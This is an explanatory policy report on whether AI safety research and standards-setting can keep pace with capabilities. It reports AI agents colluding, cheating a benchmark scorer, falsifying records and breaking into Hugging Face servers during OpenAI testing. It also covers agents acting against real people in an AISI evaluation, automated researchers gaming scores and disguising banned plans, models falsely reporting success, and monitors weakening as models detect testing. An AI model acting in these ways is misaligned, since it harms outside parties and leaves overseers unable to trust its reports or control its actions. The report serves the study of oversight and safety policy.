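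Even the corrected figure doesn't measure the probability of harm, since many such replies injure nobody. For a rare catastrophe, past conversations give no useful estimate of how often it would happen. More testing can't easily provide one. If a model passes all n independent tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which fails if the model recognises that it is being tested.

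### The size of the field

CFG says that safety research receives "only a fraction" of the resources devoted to capabilities, but gives no number. It contrasts this with pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, where spending on safety often exceeds spending on performance.

Total AI investment is easier to estimate than the share spent on safety. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities with more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, reports that this year's AI investment is on track to exceed the annual output of a top-30 national economy. That total covers much more than research, so it is a poor basis for calculating safety's share of research. Counting safety researchers is also difficult, because some work, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, improves both safety and usefulness, and CFG complains that companies present capability gains as safety progress.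 A trustworthy estimate of safety's share would require companies to report staff and computing power by purpose.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main outside account of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research; both are safety organisations. The three worked unpaid at OpenAI's premises for six days in total, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts.

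On July 8 OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal one. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but OpenAI had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks, and many of those agents looked for ways to cheat and discovered other agents. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within five days. They assigned one another work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to try to learn how the benchmark scored them, and broke into the company's servers.

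The agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated soon took part. The investigators think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached the milestones the agents reached together, so testing agents one at a time can understate what many of them can do.

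The incident also showed that these models' written reasoning was still valuable evidence for monitoring. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained falsified records of the agents' actions, all on a small scale, but the agents did little to disguise their reasoning. AISI and OpenAI expect written reasoning to become weaker evidence.

The investigation does not show that the agents wanted to escape human control. Where they explained why they wanted to alter records, their aim was to fool an automated scorer, and they were wrong about what it checked. Trying to fool the scorer resembles reward-seeking, but nobody varied the agents' beliefs to see whether their behaviour changed, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

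The investigation also does not explain how the models acquired these tendencies. Its scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's planned remedies. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts they note. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, observed that OpenAI had still not disclosed some facts. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to find root causes by rerunning the models involved, interviewing staff and searching training data for similar incidents.

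### Whether existing methods could have prevented recent incidents

The Singapore Consensus argues that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* partly supports this. It states that guardrails OpenAI already used on the systems it offers to customers would have detected the incident as unsafe. Much of the report's plan of action is familiar computer security, such as tighter network access, stronger confinement and better alerts.

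In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI responded by pausing its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightening the agents' internet access, introducing real-time monitoring and reassessing the design of its tests. By October 1 it could resume most evaluation work. The repair took about two months and needed no scientific discovery, which suggests a practice lag. Commercial pressure can't fully explain such lags, because AISI doesn't sell models.

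The claim calls for caution because OpenAI made its judgement about the guardrails in hindsight, and the outside investigators did not check it. Detecting an attack prevents harm only if someone stops the agents in time. Tighter containment also does not change the agents' tendency to cheat. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies quickly locked systems down after the summer's escapes, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with capabilities. OpenAI's plan relies partly on more monitoring of written reasoning, which its own researchers expect to become less dependable.

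Existing methods can also do more about some dangers than others. For AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, the Singapore contributors consider the science comparatively mature and see getting methods standardised and adopted as the main obstacles. For loss of control, their priorities include evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, which is a gap in the science itself.

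The evidence therefore supports the claim well for containing and monitoring agents during tests, but poorly for making the agents themselves trustworthy. A binding rule could shorten the first kind of delay today, for example by requiring developers to monitor internal tests at least as closely as their public products. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that added rules are unlikely to be enough on their own. An organisation can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster, because each release that passes without trouble makes the next risk look normal. They recommend letting safety teams delay a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship. Under a monitoring rule, those teams would need to receive the alerts and be able to stop the test.

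## Can AI systems do enough of the safety research to close the gap?

Safety research is itself a kind of AI research, so the agents that speed up work on capabilities may also speed up work on safety. The argument that the gap need not widen runs as follows:

1. AI agents write code, run experiments and analyse results for capability researchers, which makes capability research faster.
2. Safety research involves much of the same work.
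3. The same agents can therefore make safety research faster by a similar factor.
4. If both speed up equally, models improve no more than before in the time it takes to develop a safety method.

If safety and capabilities research both run twice as fast, a two-year science lag falls to one year, but the doubling time for AI time horizons also falls from seven months to three and a half. Time horizons therefore still grow about elevenfold during the lag. The practice lag may not shrink in the same way. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that people and institutions may not respond to new capabilities any faster than they do now.

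Much depends on the claim that agents help both kinds of research equally, which is the most doubtful step. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and wrote *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), said in a later essay that human alignment researchers are too scarce and slow to manage without AI.

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment

The best-known test is Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the open safety problem of how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. People will face this problem if they have to supervise models that understand more than they do. A small model stood in for the human teacher, and the student was a model with about eight times as many parameters. The student had to learn which of two chatbot replies people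 prefer, using only the teacher's error-prone labels.

The score is called the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the weak teacher's accuracy, s is the accuracy of the student trained with the teacher's help, and c is the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels. Suppose w is 60% and c is 80%. A PGR of 0.23 then means that s is 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means that s is 79.4%.

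Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison favors the agents. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Two people working eight-hour days for a week also put in only about 112 hours. The agents could submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test.

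The methods' results elsewhere are therefore more informative than the 97%. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. The researchers also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, but the gain was only half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes the idea as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. They suspect that they applied it poorly, and warn that agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they work with.

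The agents cheated too. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. Others worked out hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted any of this cheating, and they disqualified the cases they found.

Some of these qualifications are missing when the result is cited in the policy debate. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, call it a "97% performance improvement", but the figure is a share of a gap, not an improvement in performance. They also cite the result as evidence that models are acquiring research taste, the ability to tell which experiments are worth trying, whereas Wen and colleagues suggest that running many cheap experiments may make up for a lack of taste.

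### Ten measurable faults

A follow-up came closer to ordinary safety work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents reduce ten known faults, including deception, flattery of users' mistaken beliefs, and obedience to jailbreaks. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes, saw the scores and tried again. The evaluator rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

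For all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But the gains were often partial. On flattery, the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap to a perfect score in Chen and colleagues' reported comparisons.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat theirs on all seven. The researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which biases it upward. But agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own, so human guidance added little once a good test existed.

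Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This partly eases the doubts raised by the disappointing trial on Claude Sonnet 4, though the early version had already received some alignment training.

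### Two unpublished research questions

Agents do much worse when they have to decide for themselves what counts as progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the inputs to a model for tabular data no longer resemble its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit per question and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

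The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one bug in the software that ran the agents. The researchers nonetheless rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both agents began with sensible hypotheses, much like those the authors had started with. They dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, based on small tests with artificial or hand-picked data. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither started over, although each had more than half its model credit left.

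The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. In a rerun of the question about tables, GPT-5.6 Sol showed most of the same failures, but companies have since released stronger models. The result is therefore good evidence about agents in mid-2026 but weaker evidence about current ones.

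The two sets of experiments are compatible because Anthropic's agents received a score after every attempt, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to judge what evidence would settle the question. However, Epoch AI's training-method test showed that a score is not always enough.

### Why safety results are harder to check

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, AISI, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can verify success, from fuzzy ones, where there is no clear standard and experts may disagree. Capability researchers can train a model, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Safety researchers can't deploy a possibly dangerous model and wait to see whether it does serious harm, so they rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about a stronger model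 in new situations.

Even the weak-to-strong experiment relied on the researchers already having the correct labels to calculate the score, and real supervisors of superhuman models would lack those labels.

A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay adds that capability research can ultimately be judged by an objective measure such as revenue, and that its failures are recoverable. A company can try another training method if a new one disappoints, but it may not get a second attempt if it wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe.

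This difference could make the speedups very unequal. If people still had to do a tenth of capability research and half of safety research, agents that did the rest instantly would make capability research ten times as fast but safety research only twice as fast. These shares are hypothetical, since nobody has measured the real ones. Capability research has fuzzy parts too. The agents failed on the question about tables, which is not mainly a safety question, and this suggests that poor judgement will slow both kinds of research.

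Some safety research is easy to score, too. Carlsmith is most optimistic about work that people can check through experiments or formal methods, and proposes using a lot of it to help automate the rest safely. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a safety researcher reports that agents became far more useful over six months, and expects larger gains in empirical than in conceptual work.

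Chen and colleagues report results that support this, but they also identify two kinds of fault for which it may not work. A fault that nobody has anticipated has no benchmark for agents to improve on. Other faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each experiment takes much longer than 30 minutes. They therefore warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. They did not test whether their gains persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training in which Højmark and colleagues saw reward-seeking grow.

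### Trusting research by the systems under study

A company that uses its current model to assess the next one depends on the honesty and competence of the kind of system it is trying to assess. A model with hidden aims could sabotage the assessment. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could produce a convincing but false assurance of safety even if no agent means to deceive.

One reason is that training rewards agents for work people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones people miss. Agents also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Models already misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time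 and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

Agents built on the same model are also likely to share blind spots. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. If all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and all miss the flaw when it is wrong, that chance is at least 10%. A reviewer who treated the ten studies as independent would be far too confident in their combined result, even if every study reported its own uncertainty correctly.

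Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 both to power their agents and to check them for cheating, so the check may have missed whatever that model tends to overlook. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, but the true rate could be higher. In most of the confirmed cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, though some agents tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

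Having people check everything would remove much of the speedup. Researchers are working on ways to split a hard judgement into easier ones that people can check, but Bowkis and colleagues find that existing schemes have no good way to recombine answers whose errors are related.

### Better models and more computing power

AI companies have long argued that safety researchers need more capable models to study. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, tested this claim on 477 safety papers and posts published from 2019 to 2025. An AI classifier labeled only 2.7% as needing a frontier model for their central result. It labeled another 32.9% as materially helped by stronger models, and the remaining 64.4% as using weaker models or none. Among the most cited work, the share that needed a frontier model was 7.3%.

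The classifier's labels are rough and matched the author's own on only five of ten papers, although none of the disagreements were about whether a paper needed a frontier model. The sample also leaves out unpublished work inside AI companies, which probably most needs their newest models. Even so, the figures suggest that much useful safety research does not have to wait for better models. Evaluation and monitoring benefit more from better models than theory does.

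Companies could also move computing power from capability research to safety. Fist and Khan want the US government to prepare incentives for this, in case automated research becomes dangerous. Agents cost little to run on well-defined problems. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour in model fees, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. But the Claude agents that failed on open-ended questions had money left over, so they would probably have failed even with a larger budget.

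Good tests and good judgement are scarcer. David Africa, who graded the agents' paper on personas, argues that funders should stop paying for the capacity to run experiments and invest heavily in researchers who choose the right questions. His advice goes too far for faults that take days of agent work to observe, because experiments on them will remain expensive.

### What keeping up would look like

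Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track whether AI is automating safety research as quickly as capability research, using tests, staff surveys and randomised trials, which take more effort. They also want companies to check in hindsight how well human reviewers caught errors. In March 2026 they found little data on whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams, or on how often AI's mistakes get past reviewers.

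Equal gains in productivity would be encouraging but insufficient, because more research does not necessarily mean better protection. A test across generations of models would be more convincing. Agents would develop a safety method using only existing models. Independent researchers would then try it on the next generation before release, including on copies in which they had planted flaws without telling the agents. Automated safety research would be keeping up on the dangers tested if the method found or removed those flaws, and if this held for several generations without the work taking longer relative to the growth in capabilities. Chen and colleagues propose a related exercise, in which a model learns to predict the next generation's faults from those of earlier generations.

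Their own trial on the early version of Claude Opus 4.8 is the closest so far, but it covered only one model and ten faults researchers already knew how to measure. Agents would also have to help discover new faults and build tests for them, but METR reported in its November update that none of the evaluations designed by models proved useful.

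## What is the case that progress will be gradual enough for standards to keep up?

The best-known case for gradual change allows for rapid improvement in AI models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if research moves very fast. By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Interest in the essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed some users, but they wrote in a guide on their newsletter of the same name that anyone persuaded by that disappointment had possibly misunderstood the thesis.

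Although models have improved, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast society transforms. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, regulators mainly have to keep up with the uses of AI, which change more slowly than the models.

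### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use. Each stage has its own limits on its speed, and most economic effects come only at the end.

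The main example is electricity, which brought little benefit in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Large gains came only after factory owners had redesigned whole buildings around production lines, reorganised the work and changed how they hired and trained people.

In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Use has since grown faster than forecasters expected, but AI still assists with a small share of work. The share was 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, while most forecasters had predicted 4%, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

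Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of prediction software in decisions about individuals, such as predicting the risk of crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods can fail in ways that testing misses. In internal tests, a sepsis detection tool from the health software company Epic seemed accurate, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis.

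In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. He expects driverless cars to spread slowly because companies must deal with regulations city by city.

### Limits on data, experiments and computing power

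The need to learn from real-world experience can also slow AI research. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that the period of learning from the internet is over and that AI must now learn by doing. This can be very quick in a game. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, took hours to become better at chess than any human by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved in a similar way, as better driving allowed more realistic trips, which produced better data. But this took more than two decades because companies could not safely expand too far in each round.

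Other kinds of work face similar obstacles. Organisations leave much of their knowledge unwritten, and privacy rules keep some records from AI companies. New knowledge in medicine or economics often requires experiments on people, which societies will not let companies scale up freely.

Computing power may also become a tighter limit on progress, and some forecasters who expect much faster progress agree. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared events with their own scenario, AI 2027, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a year. Measurable progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace in February 2026 and about 75% by July. They expect training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, which would slow progress unless research done by AI makes up for it.

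Narayanan and Kapoor add that a larger field doesn't necessarily produce new ideas faster. They cite a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas are less likely to catch on in fields that publish more papers. This is weak evidence for a slowdown in AI, because reasoning models sped up progress without replacing the transformer, the design behind most language models.

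### Learning from use

Slow adoption gives people time to find faults while the damage is small. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations will not trust an AI system with important decisions until it has performed reliably in less critical work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, its owner will shut it down long before giving it more important work.

If each model is a modest step from the last, regulators can revise a test instead of starting again. The longer they wait between revisions, the more capabilities will have changed. If time horizons double every seven months, they grow 3.3-fold between annual revisions. If they double every four months, they grow eightfold, and last year's test may no longer be informative.

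Regulators have learned before from how technologies performed in use. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse to which automated trading is thought to have contributed, they introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply. The self-driving car company Cruise took a more aggressive approach than its competitor Waymo, and fell behind partly because it lost its licence.

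But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that social media went differently. When a car crashes, investigators can usually tell whether it had failed, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms cause, and regulators were slow to act. Learning from use therefore depends on tracing harm to its source, which will be easier for a faulty medical device than for a chatbot that slowly changes what people believe.

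### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel on the future of AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) includes forecasts from 339 experts, most of which fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports a later survey, conducted from April 20 to May 11. In that survey, 264 of the experts and superforecasters had also answered the panel's first survey in 2025.

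The survey asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

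The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance. Assuming that AGI does arrive this century, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree before 2100. A forecaster who held all the median expert's views would put the overall chance of agreement at 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so that chance would not pass 50% until the late 2050s.

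These dates suggest that the economy as a whole will change gradually, but they give little guidance on when safety standards will be needed. A model could help someone attack a hospital's network long before it outperforms leading lawyers, architects and accountants. The panel also allowed for rapid change. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to electricity's, and another 35% chance that it would be greater, for example comparable to agriculture's.

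The panel has also underestimated how fast capabilities would improve. The median expert expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR reported one of 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had closed. In Murphy and colleagues' report, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. People had already solved one of these seven famous mathematics problems, and according to Todd, AI seems to have solved another in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

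Todd found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue, but correctly predicted that GDP and employment would not show large effects yet. He mainly scored questions he had answered himself, so the record is incomplete. The pattern fits Narayanan and Kapoor's theory, in which capabilities can advance quickly while the economy changes slowly, but it also fits the early part of a rapid scenario. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* makes this objection, accepting that effects may be gradual at first but denying that this makes AI a normal technology.

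### A sequence for standards

Narayanan and Kapoor do not set out a timetable for AI safety standards, but their argument suggests an order of work:

1. Regulators apply the rules that already cover medical devices, aircraft, cars and other products, whether or not those products contain AI.
2. Governments require companies to report incidents and disclose how people use their systems.
3. Researchers, companies and regulators use this evidence to agree on methods of testing and risk reduction.
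4. Legislators or regulators make those methods binding.

The first two steps can bind companies immediately. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, likewise concludes that the essay's argument does not apply to laws against present harms, such as deepfakes. On the gradual view, only detailed rules based on immature tests or on dangers nobody has yet observed should wait.

Waiting reduces the risk of writing the wrong categories into law. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if a law labels all insurance software high-risk, it could treat a program that reads scanned documents like one that decides claims. Well-timed rules can also help an industry grow. After the US aviation regulator set clear requirements for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly.

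They also prefer rules on how people use AI to rules on how companies develop models, because a developer can't foresee every use. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Email filters and secure browsers are better able to stop the fraud. A standard based on this view would place fewer duties on frontier developers than their own safety frameworks do, and more on the companies that build and use AI products.

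### Sudden jumps, internal use and lone attackers

Steady average progress can hide a jump in one dangerous skill. If a new model is 2% better at nine skills and 100% better at a tenth, its average improvement is only about 12%. Claude Mythos Preview made this kind of jump in exploiting software flaws. If a standards body began seeking consensus only after such a jump, the public would be exposed while it deliberated.

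Kapoor and Narayanan reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that society has already absorbed one such change. For years, free automated tools have found software flaws at a scale no person can match. These tools became mainly defensive because developers could use them on their own systems first. But they concede that earlier changes in computer security were painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk again.

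Internal use is a more serious problem for standards based on lessons from public deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. But the attack on Hugging Face began during OpenAI's own testing, so a rule covering only products in public use would not have applied to it.

AI companies can also adopt their own models without waiting for hospitals or city governments. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that, within a year or two, automation will expand each leading company's effective workforce from thousands to hundreds of thousands. Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in October, which suggests that even this much extra labour might not speed up progress by the same proportion.

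*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test agents regularly on open-ended research to get early warning of such a discontinuity. The warning would help only if a rule for internal models were ready to take effect, because a process that takes years would finish too late if it started only then.

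Slow adoption also does not stop a single capable attacker. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI's effects on jobs have been slow, but thinks that its cyber and biological risks may justify restrictions on what companies release (Thompson, 2026). Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new capability, which the history of electricity does not help to answer.

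The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the theory more broadly, including its claims about slow adoption and limits on research, and objects to giving "speculative" risks a lower priority. Narayanan and Kapoor use that word for catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent. They consider the risk speculative because further research might show that it is actually zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032 until new measurements settled the question. But astronomers can expect their view of an asteroid to improve, whereas AISI has found that models are becoming harder to monitor, so waiting may not bring clearer evidence about misalignment.

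### Resilience as a defence that needs no forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer to these objections is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They distrust estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe because there is no set of similar past events from which to calculate it. Resilience measures don't depend on such estimates because they are useful across many possible futures. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and governments can pay experts to find flaws in hospital software. Both measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

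The alternative is to restrict who can obtain powerful models. Kapoor and Narayanan think this can delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most, because models that anyone can download follow closely behind the leading ones. They do see some value in testing models before release, if it gives defenders time to prepare.

Building resilience is slow, like any other change that depends on many organisations. If hospitals are slow to adopt AI for treating patients, they will probably be slow to adopt it for defending their networks. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have invested too little in resilience, and blame a US policymaking process that offers too many chances to block action. Attackers don't have to go through such a process, so slow adoption may hurt defenders more than attackers.

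Some resilience measures depend on forecasts of AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor favour incident reporting, early warning systems and whistleblower protection however AI develops. They also cautiously support open model releases, but admit that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Governments therefore need to settle the debate about speed before supporting open releases, but not before adopting the other three measures.

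### What would count for or against the gradual view by the end of 2028

| What to watch | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of work, and productivity | Both rise slowly while models keep improving | Sudden large gains or job losses across several sectors |
| Dangerous new skills | Defenders fix most weaknesses before attackers exploit them | Attackers cause major damage within weeks of a new skill appearing |
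| Incidents | Early failures are small, and the fixes prevent repeats | The first clear failure is catastrophic, or similar failures recur despite fixes |
| Open-ended research by AI agents | Experts keep rejecting the results, even from newer models | Experts accept the results, and progress speeds up without more computing power |
| Forecasts of world events | AI stays roughly level with trained human teams | AI clearly outperforms those teams |

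The last row is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own predictions, and it is already in doubt. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Matching them does not refute the prediction, but a clear lead over human teams would. Such a lead would also count against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, but it would not show that organisations adopt AI quickly.

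Regulators deciding when to set standards can learn more from attacks and incidents than from economic statistics. Employment and GDP could stay on trend until the day one attacker causes a disaster, and a regulator who relied on them would get no warning.

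## How long does it take to write a safety standard?

Formal AI standards have taken roughly three to five years to write. If a government requests one only after a dangerous capability appears, several generations of models will probably be released before the standard is finished. Some other routes take less than a year, but they produce documents that have less legal force or that fewer people have agreed to.

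### From proposal to legal recognition

Private bodies write most technical standards. For AI, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international standards together. Their European counterparts are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national institutes such as Germany's DIN. A formal standard usually goes through these steps:

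1. A member or a government proposes a standard, and the standards body decides whether to take on the work.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft.
3. The wider committee comments on it. ISO and IEC call this version the committee draft.
4. National institutes publish the text for comment and vote on it, a stage the European bodies call the enquiry.
5. The working group answers the comments, and the members hold a final vote.
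6. The standards body publishes the standard.
7. If the standard supports a law, the government decides whether to recognise it. In the EU, the European Commission checks the text against the law and then cites it in the Official Journal, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

Committees work by consensus, which here means that no important group still objects to a major point. One determined group can therefore hold up a text that most members would accept.

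*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, cites Chris Meserole as saying that ISO and IEC took four to five years to produce their AI risk-management standard, which he called far too long. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers that would have more influence over the rules if industry wrote them.

EN 18286, a European standard whose development is better documented, took almost as long. It specifies a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to make sure its AI systems meet the law. It was the first standard written to support the AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The table combines dates from the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline; Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*; the stage record in CEN's *Artificial intelligence*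 (2026); and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

| Stage of EN 18286 | End date | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, from the Commission's request in May 2023 | October 30, 2025 | 29 months |
| Public enquiry | January 22, 2026 | 12 weeks |
| Answering comments and final vote | June 11, 2026 | 20 weeks |
| Adoption | July 12, 2026 | 1 month |
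| Legal recognition | October 14, 2026 | 3 months |

The whole process took 41 months, and about 70% of that passed before the public enquiry began. Abolishing the enquiry would have saved less than three months.

### Why the European standards are late

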